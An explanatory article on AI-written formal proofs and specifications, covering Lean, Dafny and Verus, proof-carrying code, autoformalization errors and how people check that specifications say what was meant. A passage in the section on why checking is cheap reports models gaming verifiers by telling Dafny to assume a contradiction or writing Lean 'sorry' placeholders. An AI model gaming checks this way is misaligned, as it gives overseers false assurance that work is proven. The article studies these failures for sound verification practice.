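# AI-written proofs and specifications, and how people and machines check them

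## What an AI hands over and what a checker can confirm

Formal verification means proving that a program, a machine or a piece of mathematics has a stated property, in a language precise enough for software to check. For a long time, most people avoided it because it took so much work. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof script. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude had formalized a simplified version of the existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines. The Indian Express reported both figures in October 2026.

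A program checks the proof, and people read the statement it proves and the definitions that statement uses. If this arrangement works, it is because nobody has to read 13 million lines. An AI that writes a program can also deliver a precise statement of what the program should do and a proof that the program does it. How far a stranger can then rely on the program depends on what the checker checks and what the reader still has to check.

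### The parts of a verified result

A specification is a statement in a formal language of what a program, system or theorem must satisfy. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast it with a unit test in *ALGOVERI*, a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms. A unit test checks one value, such as f(3) = 5, while a specification covers every valid input. The specification comes with an implementation, which is the code that runs, and proof artifacts, which never run and are there only for the checker.

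Many specifications concern something outside mathematics, such as a processor or a power grid. A proof can't be about the physical object itself, only about a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the object. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) models PTX, a low-level instruction language for graphics processors (GPUs), in 2,629 lines of definitions. Its theorems about a handful of GPU programs, 454 instructions in all, take 34,034 lines with their proofs. Anyone who wants to know what the result means has to read the definitions and the theorem statements, but can leave checking the proofs to a machine.

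A formal proof is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by a rule on a fixed list. It is one kind of certificate, an object that shows a property holds and is hard to find but easy to check. For example, the numbers 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. They take some trial and error to find, but one multiplication is enough to check them.

People and AIs write formal proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean. Most of a proof assistant is there for convenience, including its notation, its libraries and the procedures that search for the next step. The kernel decides whether a proof is accepted. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) describes it as a well-delimited and fairly simple piece that rechecks every proof produced outside it. With an automated verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, a person or AI annotates a program, the tool works out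 what would have to be true for the annotations to hold, and an automatic solver tries to prove it.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verified claim to be true: the checker, the axioms, the definitions, the models and the specification. *Metamath Zero* (2019) suggests that "correctness-critical" is a more accurate term than "trusted", since a component can belong to the base without deserving any trust. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), a computer-assisted result about sorting, shows how to keep the base small. The search program is outside the base because it produces a certificate that a second program checks. The second program is also outside, because the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked a proof that it is correct. Isabelle's own proof checking is inside, and the paper does not claim that the base is free of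 bugs.

### The largest number in a list

The pieces are easy to see in a function that returns the largest number in a list. The Dafny version below is adapted from Debian's *maximum.dfy*, with new names and small changes. Debian's file is a copy of one in Dafny's test suite.

```
method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= m
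{
  m := s[0];
  var i := 0;
  while i < |s|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |s|
    invariant m in s
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> s[k] <= m
  {
    if s[i] > m { m := s[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Here |s| is the length of the list, and positions start at 0. The `requires` line is a precondition, so the caller must supply a non-empty list. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, so the result must be in the list and no element may exceed it. The heading and these lines together are the specification.

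The code goes through the list and keeps the largest element so far in m. For the list 3, 8, 5, m starts at 3, changes to 8 at the second element and stays at 8. A test run would confirm this for that one list, but a proof has to cover lists of every length, so it must hold for any number of passes through the loop. A loop invariant, which is a claim that holds before the loop starts and after every pass, makes this possible. In this program it has three parts: i is between 0 and the length of the list, m is in the list, and none of the first i elements exceeds m.

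The slides for Instituto Superior Técnico's *Software Specification* explain that Dafny proves two things about an invariant. The invariant must hold on entry to the loop, and the loop must preserve it, so that if it holds before a run of the loop body, it also holds afterwards. On entry, i is 0 and m is s[0]. The invariant holds then because the list is not empty, so s[0] is in it, and there are no elements before position 0 that could exceed m.

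Proving preservation takes a little more work. Suppose the invariant holds at the start of a pass. We also know that i < |s|, since otherwise the loop would have stopped. Let m′ be the value of m at the end of the pass.

- If s[i] > m, the code sets m′ = s[i], which is an element of the list. Each earlier element s[k] satisfies s[k] ≤ m < s[i] = m′, and s[i] equals m′.
- If s[i] ≤ m, the code leaves m alone, so m′ = m, which was in the list already. The earlier elements do not exceed m by assumption, and s[i] does not exceed it because that is the case at hand.

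Either way, none of the first i + 1 elements exceeds m′. Since i was less than |s|, i + 1 is at most |s|, so the whole invariant holds for the new values. When the loop ends, i is no longer less than |s|, and the invariant bounds it by |s|, so i = |s|. The first i elements are then the whole sequence, so no element exceeds m, which is the postcondition. The loop ends because |s| − i shrinks by one with each pass and cannot fall below zero, and Dafny works this out without a hint.

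None of this argument appears in the file. The author supplies the three invariant lines, and Dafny works through the cases. If the invariant is missing, the proof fails. The course notes *Setup & Installation* explain, for a similar exercise, that Dafny then has no information about what m represents halfway through the loop. The proof also fails if the invariant is wrong. For example, an invariant saying that each of the first i elements is strictly smaller than m fails on the first pass. So a person who gets this program from an AI can skip the loop and the invariant and read only the four lines at the top.

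The statements need to be read because the checker confirms that the proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody wanted. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats these as separate questions and claims to answer only the first. Dafny's introductory guide likewise notes that the tool proves that code matches its annotations, assuming that the annotations are correct. The exercise in the course notes lacks the line `m in s`, so a function that returned some enormous number would satisfy it.

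The test-suite file contains a small safeguard against that kind of gap, a lemma that the specification allows only one answer. If two numbers both meet it, each is in the list and so neither exceeds the other, and they are equal. That rules out a loose specification, though not a mistaken one. (The file also has a comment that calls the two postconditions "preconditions". Dafny passes over the slip, since comments lie outside what it checks.)

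The same limit applies to any prose that accompanies a proof. OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and supplied both a paper and a Lean proof. The Indian Express reported that a preprint argued the Lean proof does not follow the paper's reasoning. A kernel has no access to the paper, so it could accept a proof that departs from it.

### Why checking is cheap, and why honesty drops out

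Someone had to come up with the invariant above from among unlimited possible claims about i and m, while checking it only required looking at the entry and two cases. This difference in effort tends to grow with the size of the problem. A checker goes through a proof once and, at each step, checks only whether the named rule fits. Whoever looks for the proof must choose among many possible steps at every point and will often choose badly.

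Recent measurements show that checking can be fast. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026), which attaches a certificate to each automatic rewrite of a program, reports a median checking time of 2 milliseconds and a worst case of 1.3 seconds. But checking can take much less computation than finding a proof and still be slow, because some proofs consist largely of computation. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports that compiled code ran its checks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Lean's kernel did. Its main proof therefore accepts the compiled results without a kernel check, which adds Lean's compiler and runtime, a C compiler and an arithmetic library to the trusted base. The paper also describes a second proof in which the kernel evaluates everything.

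A checker's verdict depends only on the statement, the proof and the rules, so a valid proof is equally good no matter who wrote it or why. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project that relies on this fully. Its human participant reviews no proofs, and trust rests on the kernel and the statement, regardless of which model wrote the proof or how fluent its explanation is.

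This covers only the validity of the proof. An author who is dishonest, or merely seeking reward, can still swap the statement for an easier one, slip in an assumption from which anything follows, or exploit an error in the checker. Zhao and colleagues saw models do some of this. In Dafny a model could tell the verifier to assume a contradiction, and in Lean it could write `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. The Lean reference therefore classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", along with code written to deceive, and recommends checking them with a separate tool, `comparator`. The author's motives stop mattering only if the receiver fixes the statement in advance and refuses every such shortcut.

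A rejection, for its part, says little about the result. The program may be perfectly correct and the proof one invariant short.

### Code that arrives with its proof

Trusting a small checker instead of the author is an old idea in proof assistants, called the de Bruijn criterion. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) explains it as the requirement that a small checker guarantee the correctness of all the mathematics in a system. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light, an extreme case, has only several hundred lines of code.

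Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied the idea to programs from untrusted sources. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which sets out the operations a program may perform and the conditions it must maintain. A fixed procedure computes a logical formula, called the verification condition, from the program and the policy. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof with the code. The receiver recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks the proof against it. If the proof is valid, the receiver runs the program without further safety checks.

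Recomputing the formula protects against tampering. If somebody alters the code in transit, the formula will usually change and the old proof will no longer fit. If an altered program and proof still pass, the altered program is safe too. Necula's proof checker was simple enough that a naive version would take a couple of pages of code.

An earlier experiment had shown that this was practical. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wrote network packet filters, small programs that run inside the operating system and pick out the packets an application wants. Validating a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was done only once. According to the paper's *Performance Comparisons* section, the standard alternative, an interpreter that checks each memory access as it happens, was about ten times slower per packet. For one filter, the time saved made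 up for the validation time after 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on their network. Necula and Lee also considered digital signatures, which would probably be faster to validate but establish only where the code came from, not whether it is safe.

The difficulty of producing proofs held the scheme back. Necula thought it unlikely that proving programs safe in this way would scale to realistic sizes, and hoped compilers would produce the proofs along with the code. An AI that writes proofs is another possible source, and the receiver would check them in the same way.

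A descendant of the scheme now exists for Linux. The Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant) lets users load small programs in a format called eBPF if a built-in verifier judges them safe. The verifier tracks the range of each value separately, so it rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example. A program writes u bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then at most 800 − u more, starting at position u. The second write can never pass byte 800. But the verifier tracks only that the start and the length each lie between 0 and 800, so it concludes that the write might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

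With proof-carrying code, the Linux kernel instead generates the formula "the program gets here, and the write ends past byte 800". An untrusted solver outside the kernel looks for a refutation. For this program, the refutation has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Each step names one of 50 rules and the earlier steps it uses. The decisive step establishes that u + (800 − u) = 800, and the last is a contradiction. There are 50³³ (about 10⁵⁶) ways to choose the rules for 33 steps, not counting the choice of what to apply them to. A solver has much better methods than trying them all, but the checker only has to check the listed steps in order.

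Keel comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable. It replaces an earlier checker in which Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs. They list what must still be trusted when using Keel: the part of Linux that writes the formula, their formal models of machine arithmetic and of a fragment of C, their description of the Linux functions that Keel calls, the printer that turns the model into C code, and the C compiler. The solver and the user who sent the certificate do not have to be trusted.

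### Lean, Dafny and Verus

Lean differs from the automated verifiers Dafny and Verus in how much of the proof the author has to write and in what a reader has to trust. Dafny is a programming language designed for verification. Verus, introduced by Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2023), adds specifications and proofs to programs in the existing language Rust. Both rely on an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether logical formulas about things like numbers and arrays can be true. To prove a statement, the solver typically tries to show that its negation cannot be true.

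Zhao and colleagues give one task in all three languages: in a sorted list, find the first position whose element is at least as large as a given target.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author adds to specification and code | three invariants, one assertion | six invariants, a termination measure, conversions between machine and mathematical integers, a block of proof | facts passed along as arguments, named lemmas, proof commands |
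| The machine fills in | the remaining logic | the remaining logic | routine arithmetic and the assembly of the full proof |
| The result passes if accepted by | the solver Z3 | the solver Z3 | Lean's kernel |
| Gemini-3 Flash's success on the 77 tasks | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

The scores are out of date, because the bottom row describes a model from December 2025 and the Fermat formalization shows how far Lean proofs had come by September 2026. The order of the languages is more interesting, because six of the seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested did best in Dafny, and the seventh did too when it had ten attempts at each task. Neither Verus nor Lean was consistently ahead of the other, and GPT-5.3 Codex scored the same in both.

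Leino (2017), in *Accessible Software Verification with Dafny*, compares the hints that Dafny needs to the type annotations that ordinary programmers occasionally write to help a compiler. The comparison is fair for the largest-number function but less so as programs grow. According to the Verus guide, SMT solvers usually cannot carry out a proof by induction unaided, so the programmer has to lay out the induction. A solver can also run forever or return "unknown", leaving the author to guess which hint was missing. In Lean, the author has to write more but has more control over each step.

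Lean takes extra work, but its trusted base is small. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the kernel at about 5,000 lines of C++. The trusted base also includes the axioms, normally the three standard ones that *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) lists for its main theorems. Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem. A suspicious reader can also check the proof with a different kernel. Slides from the Lean project (2026) name independent kernels written in Rust and in Lean itself.

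A reader who accepts a Dafny proof relies on three programs. The lecture slides *Dafny* show the Dafny verifier passing its work to a tool called Boogie, and Boogie passing it to Z3. An error in any of the three could let a false claim through. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), which argues for moving from solvers to Lean, puts Z3 and a rival solver, cvc5, at hundreds of thousands of lines each, with no formal proof that either is correct. Those line counts measure how much code there is to inspect, not how much of it is wrong. For Verus, *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) gave the first soundness proof for a significant subset of the language. The proof covers the design of Verus but not its implementation, and Verus still takes the behaviour of common Rust libraries as axioms.

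A system can use a solver without trusting a large body of code, though. The refutations for Linux are found by cvc5, an untrusted solver with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. It writes out its reasoning as a certificate, and a much smaller program checks every step. An error in cvc5 can therefore lead to a rejected certificate, but it cannot get an unsafe program past a sound checker.

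## Turning a requirement into a formal specification

The tools described so far all take a statement in Lean, Dafny or Verus as input. People usually begin with a sentence in English, which someone, increasingly an AI, has to translate.

Sometimes the same AI translates a problem into a formal statement and proves it. In *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), mathematicians gave the AI system AxiomProver an open problem in ordinary mathematical prose and the one-line task "State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean". AxiomProver returned one file with its formal statement of the conjecture, which determined exactly what it had to prove, and another with the proof.

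Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, separates writing a formal statement from proving it. Fifty of its Lean statements come from an open-source library that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI pipeline translated the rest, and Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, reviewed each translation. An AI that attempts the benchmark must prove or disprove exactly these statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about DeepMind's library, reports that OpenAI took the statement for its Navier–Stokes proof from the library and changed only details such as notation, rather than writing its own.

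### How much to ask for

A specification can demand very little or a great deal of a program, such as a function that compares a typed password with the one on file.

A minimal requirement is that the function never crashes, for instance by reading past the end of a list. This requirement is the same for every program, so nobody has to write it down. Dafny checks list positions automatically, and without the precondition `|s| > 0` it would reject the first line of the largest-number function because it could read past the end of an empty list. But never crashing doesn't make a function correct, since a password checker that accepts every password doesn't crash either.

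Memory safety means that a program reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use. A memory-safe program can still crash. For example, a Rust program that tries to read past the end of a buffer normally stops at once, while a C program that makes the same mistake may keep running and send an attacker whatever was stored there. One memory-safety policy can cover many programs, so Linux can apply the same rules to every eBPF program that a user loads. But memory safety doesn't guarantee that a program does what it was written to do, and a function that accepts every password can be memory-safe.

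Full functional correctness requires the right output for every allowed input. Here, the function must return true exactly when the two passwords are equal. Each program needs its own specification of this kind, which can be long. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 programming-contest problems with specifications, code and proofs in Verus. The longest program has 334 lines, the longest specification 220 and the longest proof 1,769.

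Even a full functional specification usually leaves out running time. The obvious way to compare passwords is character by character, stopping at the first difference. This gives the correct answer, but it takes slightly longer the more leading characters the guess gets right. An attacker who can measure the time precisely can work out the password one character at a time. For eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, instead of up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion.

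A security specification has to define the attacker. For a password checker, if the attacker can choose guesses and count the function's steps, the requirement might be that the number of steps for any given guess doesn't depend on the stored password. A proof of this has to compare two runs of the program, not just follow one, and it needs a formal model of what the attacker can observe. The proof doesn't cover attackers outside that model, such as one who measures the processor's power use. Functional correctness is still a separate requirement, because a function that rejects every password after a fixed number of steps would meet the security requirement.

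### From a sentence to a Lean statement

Autoformalization is the translation by an AI of ordinary language into a formal statement or proof. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is short enough to show what the translation of a statement involves:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
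  sorry
```

The translator first looks up "even" and "prime" in Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics for Lean. A definition with the right name can still have the wrong meaning. One Erdős problem concerns dividing a group into non-overlapping pieces that together contain every element. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the first Lean version used Mathlib's `Partition`, which for subgroups only requires that the pieces generate the whole group. This condition is weaker because elements outside every piece may be products of elements inside them.

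The next step is to choose types, and here n, p and q are natural numbers (ℕ). If they were integers and the statement used Mathlib's general notion of a prime, −3 would count as prime and 4 = 7 + (−3) would be allowed. The conjecture would then be easier than Goldbach's.

The order of the quantifiers also matters. In the statement above, each n gets its own p and q. If "there exist p and q" came before "for every n", a single pair of primes would have to add up to every even number.

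Finally, the translator has to add whatever the source takes for granted. A mathematician might say "every even number is the sum of two primes" and trust the listener to skip 0 and 2, but in Lean the statement is false without the condition `2 < n`. In slides about DeepMind's library, Firsching and Lezeau give the rule of thumb that a translation is probably wrong if the statement or its opposite is trivially provable. Sometimes the translation improves the source. Erdős Problem 978 asked whether a certain kind of polynomial takes infinitely many values of a certain form. After several attempts to formalize it, the published problem gained conditions, including that the polynomial's degree is greater than 3 and not a power of two.

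### Errors that Lean accepts

A statement compiles if all the names in it exist and all the types fit. Plenty of wrong statements compile.

One source of trouble is that a function in Lean must return a value for every input of its type. Where ordinary mathematics has no answer, the people who wrote the libraries picked one:

```
example : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := by norm_num
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := by norm_num
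```

Neither convention makes Lean inconsistent, but both can change what a theorem means. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a textbook exercise, which states that a non-empty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook assumes that the matrices are invertible, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The translation compiled but was false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition and does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers graded the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so at least one missed the problem.

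Swapping quantifiers can turn a true statement into a false one:

```
example : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ m : ℕ, n < m :=
  fun n => ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_succ_self n⟩
example : ¬ ∃ m : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, n < m :=
  fun ⟨m, h⟩ => Nat.lt_irrefl m (h m)
```

Confusing "for every" with "there is" can change what a formal statement means. For example, every number has a larger one, but no number is larger than all numbers. This mistake is harder to see in longer files. Erdős Problem 944 is about whether graphs with certain properties exist, and the solver can choose the set of vertices. The Lean file declared that set in advance, so the statement required such graphs on every set of vertices, however small.

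Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous, because they make everything provable:

```
example (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : 1 = 2 := by omega
```

Lean accepts a proof that 1 = 2 whenever n is both below 3 and above 5, because no such n exists and so there can be no counterexample. Real cases are less obvious. DeepMind's library once defined polynomials with odd coefficients by requiring `Odd (f.coeff i)` for every natural number i. A polynomial's coefficients above its degree are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Any claim about all such polynomials would therefore have been provable.

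An extra assumption can weaken a theorem without contradicting anything. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days translating almost an entire algebra paper into Lean. The model found and repaired gaps in the original arguments that several AI reviews had missed. But a later comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still depended on hypotheses that did not come from the paper's assumptions, so the theorem Lean had accepted was weaker than the one in the paper.

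Contributors to DeepMind's library have fixed 291 misformalizations, and *Formal Conjectures* sorts them by cause. In 140 cases the translator misrepresented the source, for example by dropping a hypothesis or using the wrong quantifier. Another 103 came from the way Lean treats types and operators, and 9 from syntax such as a misplaced bracket. The remaining 39 came from the source, which in 23 of those cases was correct but left a convention unstated.

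Letting an AI see Lean's error messages helps it write statements that compile, but more of those statements may also differ in meaning from the originals. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to translate 227 statements from university textbooks. Without tools, it produced 54 translations that compiled, and two AI judges accepted 45 of these as faithful. With Lean's feedback, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76.

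*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean, step by step. If a student forgets to transpose a matrix, the dimensions no longer match and the step won't compile. The system's repair loop then tends to put the transpose back, although it is instructed to preserve the student's meaning, including mistakes. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. An AI that translates this way is less reliable when the person has made a mistake, which is when a faithful translation would be most useful.

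### When nobody has written the requirement down

In mathematics, the translator can often rely on definitions that everybody already accepts, such as that of a prime number, without asking a customer what the terms mean. Mathlib, for instance, contains a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, a formal proof based on the statement already in DeepMind's library confirmed it.

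*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, leaving out every number that appears more than once. Each reading has a good specification, and an AI could write a correct program and proof for either, but only the user knows which reading is right.

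Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does, and "intent formalization" for automatically translating informal intent into specifications that a machine can check. He distinguishes intent formalization from autoformalization, which in his usage starts from a complete text and aims to capture all of it. A request for software is usually incomplete, so it may be better to formalize only the points most open to misunderstanding.

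How much to specify depends on how reliable the software has to be. The option that takes the least effort in Lahiri's range is a test, such as the expected result for one list. The next is a contract that the program checks each time it runs, followed by a logical contract of the kind that Dafny and Verus prove for all inputs. The last is a specification in a specialised language, complete enough to generate the program. In 3DGen, for example, AI agents translate prose descriptions of network formats into a specialised language, and a verified compiler turns the result into memory-safe programs that read incoming data. 3DGen has produced these programs for 20 standard formats.

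Lahiri and his collaborators built TiCoder to find out what users want by showing them examples. The AI writes several candidate programs and looks for inputs that give different outputs. It shows the user an input with a possible output, and the user answers yes, no or undefined. Suppose the user wants a program that returns the elements two lists share. TiCoder might show the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the output 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps repeated elements. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

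The effect is large, but the study was small and the tasks were short benchmark problems. If all the candidates share a misunderstanding, they don't disagree about it, so TiCoder doesn't ask the user about it. Lahiri points out that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for larger programs. He also notes that most programming changes existing code, where the user's intent includes everything that should stay the same. People rarely write down what should stay the same.

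Once the questions are answered, somebody still has to turn the answers into a general rule, and experts can get this wrong too. Lahiri describes an AI-written Dafny specification for the shared-elements task that required every element of the result to be in both lists and to appear only once. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A specification so weak that wrong results satisfy it is called vacuous. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed this one by also requiring every shared element to be in the result.

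Contest problems come with careful descriptions, which should make them easier to specify, but the best of ten models that Xie and colleagues tested wrote an adequate specification for only 57% of them. The researchers' own reference specifications, which an AI agent had mostly written and human experts had reviewed, also needed repairs. Checking them against deliberately wrong outputs exposed 60 that were too weak. One problem is to find the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 twice if the number is absent. Its reference specification accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

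### How often translations are wrong

For years, researchers have measured proof-writing AIs on miniF2F, a collection of 488 problems, many of them from mathematics competitions. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked every problem by hand and corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements. Many of the faulty statements had made the problem easier, for example by giving away the answer.

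Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, worked with 492 conjectures that an AI agent had translated into Lean from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. He expects relatively few errors in translating such conjectures, because they mostly involve simple operations on whole numbers and need few definitions from Mathlib.

| Statements | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All 488 in miniF2F | Ospanov and colleagues | over 300 corrected, 16 unprovable |
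| miniF2F problems, translated by the AI system Herald | Lean experts | about 66% faithful |
| The same problems, translated by the AI system Kimina | Lean experts | 88–91% faithful |
| 100 from DeepMind's library | people with help from AI tools | at least 14 unfaithful |
| 67 translations by a GPT-5.2 agent that AI judges had rejected | three human reviewers | 54 unfaithful |
| 70 translations by the same agent that AI judges had accepted | one expert | 3 unfaithful |
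| 44 integer-sequence conjectures that an AI had settled | a human reviewer | none unfaithful |

The earlier figure for Herald, 97%, came from an AI judge. Ospanov and colleagues found that this judge often dismissed small differences that changed the meaning of a statement. But it was sometimes too strict. When Kimina had one attempt at each problem in the test half of miniF2F, the AI judge accepted 59% of its translations, while the human experts accepted 88%.

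The two rows on the GPT-5.2 agent give a rough estimate of its overall error rate. Of its 198 translations that compiled, the AI judges rejected 67 and accepted 131. If the accepted ones were wrong as often as in the expert's sample, about 60 of the 198 (30%) were unfaithful.

Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, and GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the statements for each model. Across both models, it rejected 54 translations that compiled, but two other AI runs reviewed these and found real errors in only 4.

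Some simple arithmetic explains why so many rejections were mistaken. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, f the share of right ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The judge then correctly rejects a share e(1 − m) of all compiling translations and mistakenly rejects a share (1 − e)f. The proportion of rejections that point to a real error is

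e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If f and m are both 10%, this comes to 79% for a translator that is wrong 30% of the time but only 8% for one that is wrong 1% of the time, so the same judge becomes much less informative as the translator improves.

The newer models' error rate is unknown. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. The textbooks are also public, so the statements may have been in both models' training data.

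The translations of the 44 integer-sequence conjectures showed no errors, which is encouraging, but the full set of 492 may still contain some. If 7% of such translations were wrong, a random sample of 44 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. On the other hand, Adamczewski thinks that flawed statements are easier to settle, so they should have been more common among the 44 than in the full set. He still thinks some of the 492 are probably wrong, and a second proof checker found an unusual defect in five of them.

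Some errors matter more than others. Of the 14 unfaithful statements from DeepMind's library, 7 differ slightly from the original but are at least as hard to prove. Another 4 are unprovable, so any AI will fail on them. The remaining 3 are weaker than the original, so a valid proof of one could be mistaken for a proof of the real theorem.

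## Checking that a specification says what was meant

A proof checker can check a program against a specification, but it can't tell whether the specification matches what the user wanted. Lahiri calls the user the only oracle for whether a specification is correct. Writing down what the user wanted more carefully in a formal language only produces another specification, which may also be wrong. So people have to look for errors indirectly. Machines can do much of the work, but at some point a person has to judge whether a given result is right.

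### Rejecting right results and admitting wrong ones

Let S(x, y) mean that the specification accepts y as the result for input x, and let R(x, y) mean that the person who asked for the program would accept it. A specification can fail in two ways:

- It rejects a right result: for some x and y, R(x, y) holds but S(x, y) does not.
- It admits a wrong result: for some x and y, S(x, y) holds but R(x, y) does not.

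Xie and colleagues call a specification sound if it never rejects a right result and complete if it never admits a wrong one. (The soundness of a proof checker is a different matter.)

A single line can fail both ways. This is a version of an example from Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(s: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
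  requires |s| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(s, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this program. For the list 5, 3, 7 it returns 0, which is not negative, so the postcondition holds. The specification also rejects right results, since the largest of −5 and −3 is −3. Other short attempts go wrong differently:

| Postcondition | Results it allows for 5, 3, 7 | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the result is not negative | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | admits 0; for −5, −3 it rejects −3 |
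| no element exceeds the result | 7, 8, 9, … | admits 8 |
| the result is in the list | 3, 5, 7 | admits 3 |
| the result is the first element | 5 | admits 5, rejects 7 |
| the result is in the list, and no element exceeds it | 7 | nothing |

If a specification S rejects a right result, testing a program that has been verified against S tends to reveal the mistake. If each input has exactly one right result and S rejects it for some input x, the program must return a wrong result for x, because all its results satisfy S. A test on x would then show the error. Xie and colleagues use the same reasoning in reverse. When a contest website's automatic judge accepts a program and Verus proves that the program meets the specification, the specification must accept the right results, at least for the inputs the judge tests.

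A specification that allows a wrong result leaves no such trace. The correct largest-number function verifies against "the result is in the list", and testing that function cannot reveal that an incorrect one could also pass. The gap matters once a person or an AI replaces the program and relies on the proof.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap of this kind in the specification of IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. The program carried out each request exactly once, even if the request arrived twice, but the specification didn't require this. Other researchers used a small patch to turn off the removal of duplicate requests, and the patched program still verified.

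### Reading every definition

The reader starts at the top-level statement, looks up every name in it, then every name in those definitions, and stops only at definitions that many other people already rely on. In the example above, `ensures MaxCorrect(s, m)` looks fine, but the definition of `MaxCorrect` is wrong. Reading can in principle catch any error, including a misunderstanding of the request, but whether it does depends on the reader.

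A good definition in the file can also mislead readers if the postcondition doesn't use it. When Vempaty and colleagues audited an early version of their own AI pipeline, they found a program with a predicate called `ComputeXCorrect`. The postcondition left this predicate out and required only a non-negative result, which the program satisfied by returning 0.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people can judge a specification. They gave 62 people short specifications written in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen and when. Each specification was for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They averaged 45% correct, compared with 33% for random guessing, and the standard deviation of their scores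 was 20 percentage points.

Participants leaned towards calling specifications valid, which is more worrying than their average error rate. When a specification allowed a losing plan, the equivalent of admitting a wrong result, they were wrong more often than right. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Translating the formulas into English made no measurable difference, although participants preferred it.

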